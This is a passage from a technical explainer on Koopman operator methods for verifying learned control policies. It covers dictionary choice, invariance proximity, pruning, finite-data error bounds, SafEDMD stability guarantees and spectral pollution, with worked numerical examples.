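A neural network can learn the observables instead. (The hidden activations of the agent's own policy network are another candidate.) A Koopman autoencoder has an encoder E that computes the observables, a matrix A that advances them and a decoder D that returns the state. Training typically minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, averaged over the data:

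Reconstruction: ‖x(t) − D(E(x(t)))‖²
Latent consistency: ‖E(x(t+1)) − A E(x(t))‖²
Multi-step prediction: the sum over k = 1, …, m of ‖x(t+k) − D(Aᵏ E(x(t)))‖²

The latent consistency loss pushes the observables toward invariance, while the reconstruction loss discourages the encoder from collapsing to a constant. The multi-step prediction loss penalizes small errors that grow when the model applies the matrix repeatedly. This loss covers only m steps along recorded trajectories, so it provides no evidence about longer horizons.

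A low latent consistency loss can also be misleading. If we divide every encoder output by 100 and have the decoder multiply its inputs by 100, the state predictions stay the same, but the latent loss falls by a factor of 10,000.

### Reading the state back

If the observables include the state coordinates, we can decode the state linearly as x = Cz, where z is the vector of observables and the matrix C selects the coordinates. Decoding a zonotope this way adds no over-approximation. A requirement such as x₁ ≤ 5 becomes a linear inequality in z, and checking it only requires finding the largest value of x₁ over the zonotope.

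If the decoder is a neural network, computing the reachable states requires bounding the network's output over a set of lifted states, which is the kind of problem the linear model was supposed to avoid. This must be done at every time step where the property matters. Some points in the set match no real state, and training never constrained the decoder there, so its outputs at those points can be arbitrary and cause false alarms.

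*A Simulation Preorder for Koopman-like Lifted Control Systems* (Aspeel and Ozay, 2024) requires the decoder to recover every state x exactly from its lifted version. A trained decoder does this only approximately, and its loss measures the reconstruction error only at recorded states. A proof would need a bound on that error over the whole region.

A neural encoder adds less work to verification than a neural decoder does. The observables can be (x, E(x)), where x is the state and E is the encoder, so decoding stays linear while the network supplies the other observables. A verification tool then has to bound the encoder's output over the starting set, but it doesn't have to pass later sets through a network. Bounding the model's error would still involve the encoder.

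Finite lists of observables that are closed under the dynamics and also contain the state are rare, so a nonlinear decoder can be worth using if it has a simple formula. For x′ = x − x³ with x > 0, the exact observable is y = 1/x² − 1, and the decoder is x = 1/√(1 + y). Since x decreases as y increases, the endpoints of an interval for y give the exact interval for x.

### Measuring how close a dictionary is to invariant

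A measure of dictionary quality should depend only on the span V, the set of all linear combinations of the observables. Haseli and Cortés (2021), in *Generalizing Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, proved that EDMD extracts the same information about the dynamics after any invertible linear change of the dictionary. The total squared residual of the fit, ‖Ψ_Y − AΨ_X‖², does not meet this requirement because it depends on how we write the observables. For example, replacing x₁² with x₁²/100 leaves V unchanged but shrinks that observable's contribution to the total by a factor of 10,000.

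Invariance proximity, the measure behind the percentages in the table above, has this property. Let P be the projection that replaces a function with the closest function in V. Then

δ(V) = the largest value of ‖Kg − PKg‖ / ‖Kg‖ over all g in V with Kg ≠ 0

Here ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size of a function over the states. The numerator is the part of the next value that the best linear model misses. Two recent papers on pruning dictionaries, *Subspace Pruning via Principal Vectors for Accurate Koopman-Based Approximations* (2026) and *A Unified Algebraic Framework for Subspace Pruning in Koopman Operator Approximation* (2026), use an equivalent geometric formula:

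δ(V) = sin θ_max

The angle θ_max is the largest principal angle between V and the set of next-step values KV. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. If V is invariant, KV lies inside V and θ_max is zero.

The measure is easy to compute from data. Fit one matrix A forward in time and another matrix A_b backward, by exchanging the earlier and later snapshots. For an invariant dictionary, a step forward and a step back should cancel. In general,

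δ(V) = √ρ(I − A A_b)

where I is the identity matrix and ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

An example from Haseli and Cortés shows how this works. The system x(t+1) = 1 − x(t), started at 0, alternates between 0 and 1. If x is the only observable, one of each pair of successive values is always zero, so least squares gives A = A_b = 0. Then δ = 1, an error of 100 percent. With the dictionary (1, x), both fits give

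```
[ 1   0 ]
[ 1  -1 ]
```

The square of this matrix is the identity, so δ = 0. The constant function, useless by itself, is essential here.

Invariance proximity is a worst-case error over observables, but it averages the error over states. A dictionary can therefore score well and still have large errors in a small region with little data, which might be where a collision happens.

δ can also overstate the error in predicting the state. In the example from Mezić and colleagues, adding x₂² raised δ to 82.3 percent, but it cannot make the best one-step prediction of x₂ worse, because the larger dictionary includes everything in the smaller one. The large error occurs in combinations of observables that involve x₂². If the states are spread evenly over the square, x₂² enters the next value of x₂ with a weight of only 0.01. The larger model may therefore be usable for a property that concerns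 only x₂.

Finally, the computed δ means little if there are too few data. With as many independent observables as snapshots, a matrix can fit any data perfectly, so the computed δ is zero whatever the system. Uncompressed kernel dictionaries always carry this risk.

### Pruning and its limits

Haseli and Cortés developed an algorithm that starts with a large dictionary and removes what does not fit. Tunable Symmetric Subspace Decomposition (T-SSD) takes a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Each observable has a list of values at the earlier snapshots and another at the later ones. The algorithm compares the two spaces that these lists span:

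1. Compute G = Ψ_X†Ψ_X − Ψ_Y†Ψ_Y, the difference between the projections onto the two spaces.
2. Keep the eigenvectors of G whose eigenvalues lie between −ε and ε.
3. Find the largest set of combinations of the observables whose earlier and later values both lie in the span of those eigenvectors.
4. Repeat with the smaller dictionary until nothing more drops out.

The process takes at most as many rounds as there were observables. For every function in the remaining span, the relative root-mean-square error of the one-step prediction is at most ε on the data used. This span also contains every exactly invariant part of the original span. Setting ε = 1 keeps the whole dictionary and gives ordinary EDMD, while ε = 0 keeps only functions whose one-step predictions are exact on the data.

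Haseli and Cortés applied T-SSD to a Duffing oscillator with 10,000 snapshot pairs, a time step of 0.02 seconds and all 66 monomials up to degree 10. They measured the largest relative error on new data.

| Tolerance ε | Observables left | Largest error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 66 | 0.236 |
| 0.20 | 58 | 0.190 |
| 0.14 | 44 | 0.123 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 0.054 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 0 |

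The errors on new data stayed within the tolerance, although the theorem does not guarantee this. The test refitted the matrix to the new data, so these errors are a measure of the dictionary rather than the original matrix.

At ε = 0.01, the only remaining observable was the constant function. The same happened at the strictest setting for two other systems, one with a limit cycle and the other a network of five units that converge to a common value. At ε = 0.02, the Duffing dictionary had one more function, which reflected the attraction of the two stable equilibria. That function alone cannot recover both position and velocity. T-SSD does not guarantee that it will keep the state coordinates, so a verification engineer would need to check whether they were kept. The errors also apply to a single step of 0.02 seconds, while a check covering one second would need 50 steps.

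Conradie and colleagues rank the directions in a dictionary by principal angle and keep those with the smallest angles. The usual method keeps the directions that vary most in the data. With a dictionary of 100 polynomials for a Duffing oscillator, about 60 directions had small angles. A model built from directions with angles below 0.01 predicted better over short periods than a model of the same size built the usual way. Over long periods the two were similar, which is unsurprising because the angles measure only what happens in one step.

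### Training a dictionary on spectral residuals

Pruning can only select from functions that are already in the span. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *ResKoopNet*, train a neural network to find better ones. Their loss concerns the eigenfunctions φᵢ of the fitted model, each of which the model multiplies by a fixed number λᵢ at every step. They minimize the total squared spectral residual, which measures how far the real system departs from this behavior:

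J = the sum over i of ‖Kφᵢ − λᵢφᵢ‖² / ‖φᵢ‖²

Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the network fixed, computes the matrix using essentially the EDMD formula, and finds its eigenvectors. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce J. The constant function and the state coordinates stay in the dictionary throughout, which prevents trivial solutions and keeps decoding linear.

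Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a frictionless pendulum. Because the motion conserves energy, the spectrum lies on the circle of complex numbers with absolute value 1. With about 90,000 snapshots, 300 learned observables were enough for the computed eigenvalues to trace the circle. An earlier method, residual DMD (ResDMD), had used 964 observables. ResDMD calculates the same residuals but uses them only to filter the eigenvalues of a fixed dictionary. When Xu and colleagues ran ResDMD themselves, about 460 observables gave a reasonable circle. Their method therefore used about a third fewer observables than their own ResDMD run, and about two thirds fewer than the earlier one.

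In a second test, on air pressure around a wing, ResKoopNet used 250 observables, as an earlier ResDMD study had. Its leading pattern resembled the overall pressure field, which the earlier study had not recovered. A third test used recordings of more than 7,000 neurons in each of five mice watching six videos. With 50 observables, the learned eigenfunctions separated the videos clearly. Three other methods did not, though two of them used more observables (299 and 1,301). The task is fairly easy, since average firing rates alone separate the videos.

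The improvement takes more computation. Training took tens of minutes to several hours, compared with seconds to minutes for ResDMD. The pendulum results also varied considerably with network size.

None of these tests measured whether the model could support a safety proof. A small J limits the average one-step error for the state, but only up to a factor that becomes large when the eigenvectors are nearly linearly dependent. J is also only an average over the training data, like the EDMD residual.

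### Can any method certify the choice?

Colbrook, quoted by Aspeel and Ozay, calls choosing the lifting "one of the most significant open problems" in the field. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly offers ways to test or improve a dictionary of observables that has already been chosen. Mezić and colleagues recommend approximately invariant dictionaries and error measures that do not depend on how we write the observables. Conradie and colleagues allow any dictionary and estimate its errors from the same snapshots used to build the model.

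Aspeel and Ozay come closest to a certificate that covers every state. They add a set W of possible disturbances to the lifted model:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + w, for some w in W

If W is large enough, every trajectory of the real system is also a trajectory of the lifted model, which makes the model an abstraction. Aspeel and Ozay give conditions that an optimization program can use to find such a model when the real dynamics are polynomial and known. They also give a test for whether one lifted model contains all the behaviors of another. This test can rank some dictionaries, but not when neither model contains the other.

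These conditions do not directly cover a closed loop with a neural network policy, because that loop is not polynomial. None of these methods shows that a chosen dictionary is the best available, but a safety proof does not require the best one. The observables can come from physical insight, a neural network or a guess, as long as the engineer can prove a bound on the resulting model's error.

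## What do error bounds guarantee about a fitted model?

A fitted model can be wrong because its dictionary cannot express the next step, or because there is too little data to find the best matrix for that dictionary. More data helps only with the second kind of error, which is also easier to bound.

Let Ψ(x) be the vector of observables at state x and A the fitted matrix. Let A_∞ be the matrix that EDMD would return with unlimited data from the same distribution of states. The one-step error of the model then satisfies

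‖Ψ(F(x)) − AΨ(x)‖ ≤ ‖Ψ(F(x)) − A_∞Ψ(x)‖ + ‖(A_∞ − A)Ψ(x)‖

The first term on the right is the projection error, which comes from having finitely many observables. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having finitely many data points.

For the quadratic system x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.1 x(t)², with states spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x as the only observable, least squares with unlimited data gives A_∞ = 0.975. The projection error at x is |0.1 x(x − 0.75)|, which reaches 0.025 at x = 1 and has a root-mean-square value of 0.011. A fit to 100 random states typically gives a coefficient within about 0.002 of 0.975, so the estimation error is already smaller than the projection error, and another million samples would barely improve the model.

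### How much data the estimation error needs

In *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control*, Nüske, Peitz and colleagues (2022) gave the first explicit sample sizes for random systems and for systems with control inputs. Their main theorem concerns the Koopman generator, which gives the rate of change of each observable, and they extend the result to the Koopman operator.

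The fit depends on two tables of averages. The matrix C contains the average product of each pair of observables, and D contains the average product of each observable with the rate of change of each other one. The best matrix is C⁻¹D. With M samples, every average has a random error whose variance shrinks like 1/M, and Chebyshev's inequality converts that variance into a probability of being far off. For independent samples, the fitted matrix is within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − p, if

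M ≥ 3n²s² / (p ε₁²)

Here n is the number of observables, s² is the total variance of the products being averaged, and ε₁ is the accuracy the averages need for the final matrix to be accurate to ε. The factor n² appears because all n² entries must be accurate at the same time.

Halving ε requires about four times as many samples, and reducing the failure probability from 10 percent to 1 percent requires ten times as many. Converting ε to ε₁ can increase the required sample size even more. When ε is small and ‖C⁻¹‖ is large, ε₁ is roughly ε / (2‖D‖‖C⁻¹‖²), so doubling ‖C⁻¹‖ multiplies the required sample size by 16. This norm is large when some observables are nearly linear combinations of others, as high powers of the same coordinate often are.

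Drawing independent samples requires the ability to restart the system at random states. Nüske and colleagues also cover ergodic sampling, where all the data come from one long trajectory. Successive snapshots are then correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. If the correlation falls by one percent per step, for example, about 200 successive snapshots carry as much information as one independent sample.

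The ergodic theorem assumes that the starting state comes from an invariant distribution, meaning one that the dynamics leave unchanged, and that the expected value of every observable converges exponentially to its long-run average. Noise can produce this convergence, but a deterministic system cannot, except in trivial cases such as resting at a single point, because moving every state forward doesn't change an observable's root-mean-square size under an invariant distribution. Only the theorem for independent samples is therefore useful for a deterministic agent in a deterministic simulator.

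For systems with control inputs, Nüske and colleagues assume that the action's contribution to the equations of motion is proportional to the action, by a factor that may depend on the state. They collect one data set with no action and one for each action coordinate held at 1, fit a generator to each, and combine the generators into a bilinear model. With two action coordinates, this takes three data sets, each large enough to satisfy the bound.

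Nüske and colleagues tested their error bounds on a one-dimensional random process for which they could calculate every constant exactly. Over 500 simulations, the bounds overestimated the errors in individual entries of C and D by a factor of two to three, and the error in each whole matrix by a factor of about ten. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the error, a tenfold overestimate calls for about a hundred times too many samples. Inverting C makes the bounds more conservative still. *Error bounds for kernel-based approximations of the Koopman operator* (2023) reports accurate bounds for the averaged quantities in a similar test, but describes its bounds on the prediction error as "still far too conservative" and attributes this to the inversion.

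The gap is much wider in ordinary use. Nüske and colleagues fitted a bilinear model to a Duffing oscillator, using polynomials up to degree 5, and the one-step prediction error stopped improving after about 30 samples. There are 21 such polynomials in two coordinates, so for an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 10 percent, n²/(pε²) alone is 44 million. The comparison is rough because the theorem bounds the error of a matrix, while the test measured prediction error, but the formula is still not a practical way to choose a sample size for this system.

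Fassler, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator*, prove the same inverse-square-root rate by treating EDMD as a set of ordinary least-squares problems. Their proof covers deterministic and random systems, in discrete or continuous time, provided the samples are independent. The main term in their bound on the expected squared error of the matrix is

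(1/M) × (a factor for the size of the dictionary) × (a factor for the projection error)

In this form, the main term vanishes when there is no projection error and no noise, which explains why three snapshots were enough to recover the exact three-by-three matrix earlier. A poor dictionary therefore limits the best possible model and also makes that model harder to find.

Fassler and colleagues checked the rate on a chaotic map, a randomized version of it and a three-dimensional flow, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. They compared each fitted matrix with one fitted to ten million samples, so the test measured only the estimation error. The error fell at the predicted rate in every case, and the choice of dictionary mostly changed the constant factor.

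Faster rates are possible if the dictionary grows with the data. Fassler and colleagues prove that the total root-mean-square error, including the projection error, can fall faster than any fixed power of 1/M. Their proof uses Legendre or Chebyshev polynomials and requires the next-step values of the observables to be analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them exactly near every point. Many physical models meet this requirement. A policy built from ReLU units generally does not, because its output has kinks. A policy with smooth activations such as tanh can meet it, but the constant in the bound may be very large if the network responds sharply to small changes.

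If most entries of the true matrix are zero, methods from compressed sensing, which look for solutions with few nonzero entries, can recover it from fewer samples than it has unknown entries. On a ten-dimensional weather-like model, these methods reached an accuracy with 420 samples that ordinary EDMD needed 100,000 to reach. But whether the matrix is sparse depends on the dictionary, and an engineer would usually have to assume that it is.

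### Why a small average error is not enough

A bound on the total error must also cover the projection error, which comes from what the dictionary leaves out. Schaller, Worthmann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Data-Based Optimal and Predictive Control Using Extended DMD*, proved the first such bound for nonlinear systems with control inputs. They divide the state space into small cells and use tent-shaped observables, each equal to 1 at one cell corner and falling to 0 at the neighboring corners. Standard results from numerical analysis describe how the projection error shrinks as the cells get smaller.

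The cost is the number of tents. For an error of ε in d dimensions, the cells must have a width proportional to ε, which takes about 1/ε^d observables. Putting this number into n²/ε² gives a sample size proportional to

1 / (p ε^(2+2d))

With ε = 0.1, the power of ε alone contributes a factor of 10⁶ for two coordinates and 10¹⁴ for six. A robot arm with three joints already has six coordinates, an angle and a speed for each joint.

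Even this bound limits only the mean-square error over starting states (the L² error), not the error at the worst state. Suppose a model of a six-dimensional system has an error of 1 inside a box that spans a tenth of each coordinate's range, and is exact everywhere else. The box contains one millionth of the volume, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.001. If a collision happens in that box, the model could fail to predict it despite the small average error.

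This weakness is more serious when an agent chooses its actions according to the state. The bound of Schaller and colleagues holds uniformly over action sequences, so one data set covers every sequence within the allowed range. But it averages the error over starting states with the sequence held fixed, and each sequence may have its own small set of badly predicted states. The L² bound could therefore hold even if the agent chose, at every state, a sequence for which the model is wrong there.

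The estimation error does not have this problem. It equals (A_∞ − A)Ψ(x), so a bound on the matrix error gives a bound at every state:

‖(A_∞ − A)Ψ(x)‖ ≤ ‖A_∞ − A‖ ‖Ψ(x)‖

We can calculate Ψ(x) at any state, including states absent from the data. The projection error lies outside the span of the dictionary, and no similar formula bounds it. Mezić and colleagues note that pointwise bounds follow when the dictionary is exactly invariant, because the projection error is then zero.

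Conradie and colleagues compute the average projection error from data, using one additional matrix that contains the average products of the observables' next-step values. The result is exact in the limit of unlimited data but, like invariance proximity, it does not bound the error at the worst state.

### Bounds that hold at every state

Kernel EDMD offers a way out because it measures errors with a different norm. In a kernel's space of functions, a function with a small norm must be small everywhere:

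|g(x)| ≤ ‖g‖ √k(x, x)

If k(x, x) = 1, as it does for many common kernels, an error with RKHS norm 0.01 cannot exceed 0.01 at any state. A small L² norm doesn't guarantee this, because a tall but narrow spike in the error may add little to it.

Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of Koopman-based control*, explain how this leads to a uniform bound, which Köhne and co-authors proved for Wendland kernels. For an observable g in the kernel's space, the error of the predicted next value at any state in the region is at most

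(C₁ h_Y^(s+1/2) + C₂ h_X^(s+1/2)) ‖g‖

The number s describes the smoothness of the kernel. The fill distance h_X is the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest recorded state, and h_Y is the same quantity for the successor states. The bound includes both projection and estimation error, and it holds with certainty rather than high probability. The data need not be random, as long as they leave no large gaps.

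Filling the gaps takes many more points in high dimensions. On a regular grid with s = 1, halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many points with two coordinates and about 100 times as many with ten. The dictionary grows at the same rate.

The theorem also requires more smoothness as the dimension increases. According to Mezić and colleagues, F must have more than (d + 1)/2 + s bounded derivatives. With s = 1, this means at least three derivatives when there are two coordinates and at least seven when there are ten. A loop with a ReLU policy may not have even one bounded derivative. The constants depend on the norm of the Koopman operator on the kernel's space, which depends on the sizes of F's derivatives.

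Part of this bound can be replaced with a direct calculation. Conradie and colleagues use the fact that the adjoint of the Koopman operator sends the kernel function centered at x to the one centered at F(x). At a recorded state, both centers are known, so one can calculate the distance between the model's prediction and the correct kernel function. Multiplying that distance by ‖g‖ bounds the error in g. At an unrecorded state, the calculation also requires a bound on the operator's norm, which cannot be obtained from finitely many snapshots. For cases where the rigorous bounds are too loose to be useful, they offer an estimate of the expected error based on a Gaussian process, a probability model for unknown functions. This estimate can help in choosing a kernel but is not a valid basis for a safety proof.

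### From proportional bounds to stability

Suppose we want to prove that an agent brings a system to rest at a target. A uniform bound is not quite enough. Consider

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + r(t)

where r is the part that the model misses. If we know only that |r| ≤ 0.05, the state might settle anywhere within 0.5 of the target, since an error of 0.05 at every step exactly balances the shrinkage at x = 0.5. If we know that |r| ≤ 0.05 |x|, then |x| shrinks by at least 5 percent per step and converges to zero.

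The second kind of bound is called proportional, because the permitted error vanishes at the equilibrium. For a fixed policy folded into the dynamics, the general argument is short. Choose observables that are zero at the equilibrium and include the state itself. Suppose ‖A‖ = a and the residual is at most c‖Ψ(x)‖ in some region. Then

‖Ψ(x(t+1))‖ ≤ (a + c) ‖Ψ(x(t))‖

If a + c < 1, the observables shrink at every step, and the state shrinks with them. The proof applies to the real system because Ψ(x(t+1)) is the real next value of the observables. It only requires that the trajectory start in a set, such as ‖Ψ(x)‖ ≤ R, that lies entirely inside the region where the error bound holds. The shrinkage then keeps the trajectory in that set.

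*SafEDMD* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method for designing controllers from data. Ordinary EDMD may predict a small movement at the equilibrium, where the real system stays still. SafEDMD prevents this by fixing certain matrix entries at zero before fitting the rest. Like the method of Nüske and colleagues, it uses one data set for no action and one for each action coordinate, and it combines them into a bilinear model. It needs only pairs of successive states, not rates of change, which are harder to measure and usually noisier.

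With high probability, the residual r(x, u) then satisfies

‖r(x, u)‖ ≤ c_x ‖Ψ(x)‖ + c_u ‖u‖

for every state x and action u in the sampled region. Each constant is the sum of a learning part and a projection part. The learning part shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pM) + Δt², where M is now the size of each data set and Δt is the time step. The second term is there because the bilinear form is only approximately correct over a finite time step, even with unlimited data.

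SafEDMD then searches for a controller and a Lyapunov function, which is a function that is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases at every step. It does this with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that computers can solve reliably at moderate sizes. The program requires the Lyapunov function to decrease for every residual that satisfies the bound, including the actual one, so the function also decreases along real trajectories. The guarantee covers starting states inside a level set of the Lyapunov function, and no trajectory that starts there can leave.

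*Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) extends the method from stability to performance, such as a limit on how much the loop can amplify a disturbance's energy. It calls SafEDMD the first Koopman-based control method for nonlinear systems with "rigorous end-to-end guarantees", but the theorem in the SafEDMD paper proves a proportional bound only for the learning error. A corollary then assumes that a similar bound exists for the projection error. The assumption is true if the dictionary is exactly invariant, which is rare. In their later overview, Strässer and colleagues say that a rigorous projection bound for SafEDMD is missing.

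Kernel methods can fill this gap. A kernel model without regularization has zero error at every recorded state, and its error grows with the distance from the nearest one. If the equilibrium is among the recorded states, this gives a proportional bound on the total error. But the model needs as many observables as there are data points, and the computation for the basic SafEDMD design grows with the sixth power of the number of observables, so doubling the dictionary multiplies the computation by 64. An engineer therefore has to choose between a small dictionary with an assumed projection bound and a large one with a proven bound that may require too much computation to use.

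These methods also design their own controllers, whereas verification usually starts with a policy someone else has trained. The argument with a + c still applies to such a policy, provided the closed loop has an equilibrium and we know where it is. A neural network trained to hold a drone at a point may hold it a few millimeters away or circle the point slowly. If the drone settles nearby, we can move the origin to the true resting point. If it circles, it has no resting point where the bound could vanish, so a uniform bound is the best we can get.

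### How one-step errors add up

Most safety questions concern many steps. Let z(t) = Ψ(x(t)) be the real observables and ẑ(t) the model's prediction, with the same starting value. The real observables follow z(t+1) = A z(t) + r(t), where r(t) is the residual, and the model follows ẑ(t+1) = A ẑ(t). Subtracting one from the other gives a rule for the error e = z − ẑ:

e(t+1) = A e(t) + r(t), with e(0) = 0

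After T steps, each residual has passed through the matrix once for every step since it occurred:

e(T) = r(T−1) + A r(T−2) + … + A^(T−1) r(0)

If no residual is larger than ε, then

‖e(T)‖ ≤ ε (1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A‖² + … + ‖A‖^(T−1))

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the result depends heavily on the norm of A:

| Norm of A | Bound on the error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | about 26 |

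For the last row, reducing the bound to 0.1 would require a one-step error of about 0.00004. At the inverse-square-root rate, that would take roughly 68,000 times as many samples, even if the dictionary contributed no error.

The actual error can be as large as the bound. In the quadratic example with A = 0.975, the largest one-step error is 0.025, and the formula gives a bound of 0.92 after 100 steps. Starting from x = 1, the real system stays at 1 while the model falls to 0.08, so the actual error is also 0.92. Using the root-mean-square error of 0.011 in the formula would give 0.41, less than half the actual error, because the real trajectory stays at the state where the one-step error is largest.

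In other cases the formula is far too pessimistic, since the powers of a matrix can be much smaller than the powers of its norm. Take

```
[ 0.9   1   ]
[ 0     0.9 ]
```

The fitted matrix has a norm of about 1.53, and with ε = 0.01 the formula gives an error bound of about 5 × 10¹⁶ after 100 steps. But the powers of this matrix eventually shrink, and adding up the norms ‖Aᵏ‖ directly shows that the error never exceeds 1.1. Since we know the matrix, these norms are easy to calculate, and there is no reason to use the weaker formula.

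Nüske and colleagues bound the growth of the estimation error in continuous time with the factor e^(t‖L‖), where L is the matrix of the projected generator. This factor grows even for systems that converge to an equilibrium. For x′ = −x, it reaches about 22,000 after ten time units, although any initial error has almost disappeared by then. Nüske and colleagues show that assuming stability allows a tighter bound.

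The residual bound must hold at every state the real trajectory visits, so the trajectory must stay in the region where we proved the bound. We can check this one step at a time. If the predicted set, widened by the error bound, lies inside the region, then the real state does too, and the bound is valid for the next step. The derivation also requires a purely linear forecast, without the re-encoding at every step that Nüske and colleagues used for their accurate Duffing forecasts.

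### What changes with a trained agent

The theorems make assumptions about smoothness, sampling and the system staying the same, and a trained agent can violate all of these.

No finite set of snapshots can establish that a function is smooth. Two closed loops may agree at every recorded state and differ sharply in between, for example if one policy brakes hard in a narrow range of positions that the data miss. We can use the policy's weights to calculate a limit on how fast its output changes, although this limit may be very loose for a deep network. For the environment, we need either the simulator's equations or an assumption. The Lipschitz covering bounds used in reachability analysis need less smoothness than the kernel theorems, but they still depend on a constant that limits how fast the function changes.

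The data usually come from the states that the agent visits. A well-trained driving agent spends most of its time near the center of the lane, so the model's average error over those recordings is weak evidence of its accuracy near the edge of the road. If the system later visits no state more than κ times as often as it did in the data, the model's root-mean-square error can grow by a factor of up to √κ, or ten for κ = 100. If the system reaches states that were absent from the data, κ is infinite and there is no bound.

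The independence assumption is also easy to violate. A thousand episodes of 200 steps contain 200,000 snapshot pairs, but pairs from the same episode are correlated. Choosing one random pair from each episode gives 1,000 independent samples, so the formulas should use a sample size of 1,000. Conformal prediction relies on a similar assumption about the held-out samples used to compute its probability bound.

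A closed-loop model also goes out of date when the policy changes, and even a small change can invalidate a proof. Suppose the new policy's actions differ from the old ones by at most 0.1, and each unit of action changes the next observables by at most 0.5. The model's one-step error can then rise by 0.05, for example from 0.01 to 0.06. With ‖A‖ = 0.95, this would raise the error bound after 100 steps from 0.2 to about 1.2.

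By contrast, the SafEDMD bound covers every combination of state and action in the sampled region, so it still holds for any new policy that stays in that region. The data is harder to collect because the experimenter must apply actions the agent would not choose, some of which may be unsafe on real hardware.

Strässer and colleagues concede that the error bounds may be hard to compute for an unknown system, and recommend using them mainly to understand how the error depends on the system and the data. For a safety proof, it matters which constants in the bounds an engineer can calculate and which cannot be obtained from data alone.

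| Quantity | How an engineer can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Norms of the powers of A | Calculation from the fitted matrix |
| Fill distance of the recorded states | Calculation, once the region is fixed |
| Average one-step error | Estimate from new samples, valid for their distribution |
| Variances and ‖C⁻¹‖ in the sample-size formula | Estimate from data; a strict guarantee needs known limits |
| Rate at which correlations decay along a trajectory | Assumption, or analysis of a known random system |
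| Smoothness of F and the operator's norm on the kernel space | Assumption, or analysis of known equations |
| Projection part of the SafEDMD constants | Assumption, unless the dictionary is provably invariant |

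## When can eigenvalues and modes be trusted?

The error bounds above apply to predictions, but engineers often look first at the eigenvalues of a fitted matrix. Some of these eigenvalues may correspond to nothing in the real system, since even a matrix fitted with a poor dictionary has eigenvalues. Yet the eigenvalues seem to summarize the system's behavior over any length of time. For example, the system looks stable if they all have magnitude below 1.

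### What eigenvalues, eigenfunctions and modes describe

An eigenfunction is a nonzero observable φ that the Koopman operator merely multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue:

φ(F(x)) = λ φ(x)

Starting from state x, an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ has the value λⁿ φ(x) after n steps. The size of λ gives the rate of growth or decay. If λ is complex, its angle gives the frequency. In the rotating loop from the first section, φ = x₁ + i x₂ is an eigenfunction with λ = 0.7 + 0.7i, which has size 0.99 and an angle of 45 degrees. The motion therefore shrinks by about one percent per step and goes around once every eight steps.

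The eigenfunctions of a lifted model come from the row vectors w that satisfy wA = λw, with φ(x) = wΨ(x). In the exact three-observable example, the entries below the diagonal are all zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Two of the eigenfunctions are x₁ and x₁². For the third, try x₂ + c x₁². Its next value is

0.5 x₂ + (0.81c − 0.5) x₁²

This is half the original if 0.81c − 0.5 = 0.5c, which gives c = 0.5/0.31, or about 1.61.

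A Koopman mode is the vector of weights with which an eigenfunction enters the state, or any other list of measurements. For a fluid measured at a thousand points, each mode has a thousand entries and looks like a picture of the flow. Here it has two:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenfunction | Mode (weights in x₁ and x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | x₁ | (1, 0) |
| 0.81 | x₁² | (0, −1.61) |
| 0.5 | x₂ + 1.61 x₁² | (0, 1) |

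Multiplying each mode by its eigenfunction's starting value and by λⁿ, and adding up, gives the state after n steps.

The eigenvalue 0.81 is 0.9 squared because the product of two eigenfunctions is always an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. We still need x₁² to reconstruct x₂ linearly, but its eigenvalue adds no information beyond 0.9. A larger dictionary would add 0.729, 0.45, 0.25 and other products of 0.9 and 0.5, so a long list of eigenvalues may contain very little information.

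The level sets of an eigenfunction, the sets of states on which it has a constant value, also describe the geometry of the motion. All the states on one level set move to the same new level set. The third eigenfunction is zero on the parabola x₂ + 1.61 x₁² = 0, and a trajectory that starts there never leaves it. From anywhere else, the eigenfunction's value halves at every step, so trajectories move quickly toward the parabola and then more slowly along it toward the origin.

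If the eigenvalue is exactly 1, the eigenfunction never changes along a trajectory, and its level sets separate regions that no trajectory moves between. The sign of x in the success-or-failure example was such an eigenfunction. A real eigenvalue slightly below 1 often indicates regions that trajectories rarely leave.

### Why more data may not fix the eigenvalues

The spectrum of the Koopman operator contains its eigenvalues and also numbers that are almost eigenvalues, meaning that for any accuracy we choose, some observable satisfies the eigenvalue equation to that accuracy. For some operators it contains other numbers too. The eigenvalues of an EDMD matrix can miss this spectrum completely, even with unlimited data.

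Arnold's cat map, a standard example in the theory of chaos, shows how. The state is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and one step takes (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y), keeping only the fractional parts. Start with the observable ψ₁ = cos(2πx) and take successive next values:

ψ₂ = cos(2π(2x + y)), ψ₃ = cos(2π(5x + 3y)), …

The product of any two of these functions averages to zero over the square. If the dictionary consists of the first n functions, EDMD predicts all but the last perfectly, because the next value of each is the following function in the dictionary. The next value of ψₙ is ψₙ₊₁, which is not in the dictionary and is uncorrelated with every function in it, so the best linear prediction is zero.

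Every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is 0, and the model predicts that all the observables vanish after n steps. But the map preserves area, so the root-mean-square size of an observable never changes. The true spectrum is the unit circle, the set of complex numbers with absolute value 1. However large n is, the fitted eigenvalue 0 is an example of spectral pollution, and the matrix misses the entire circle.

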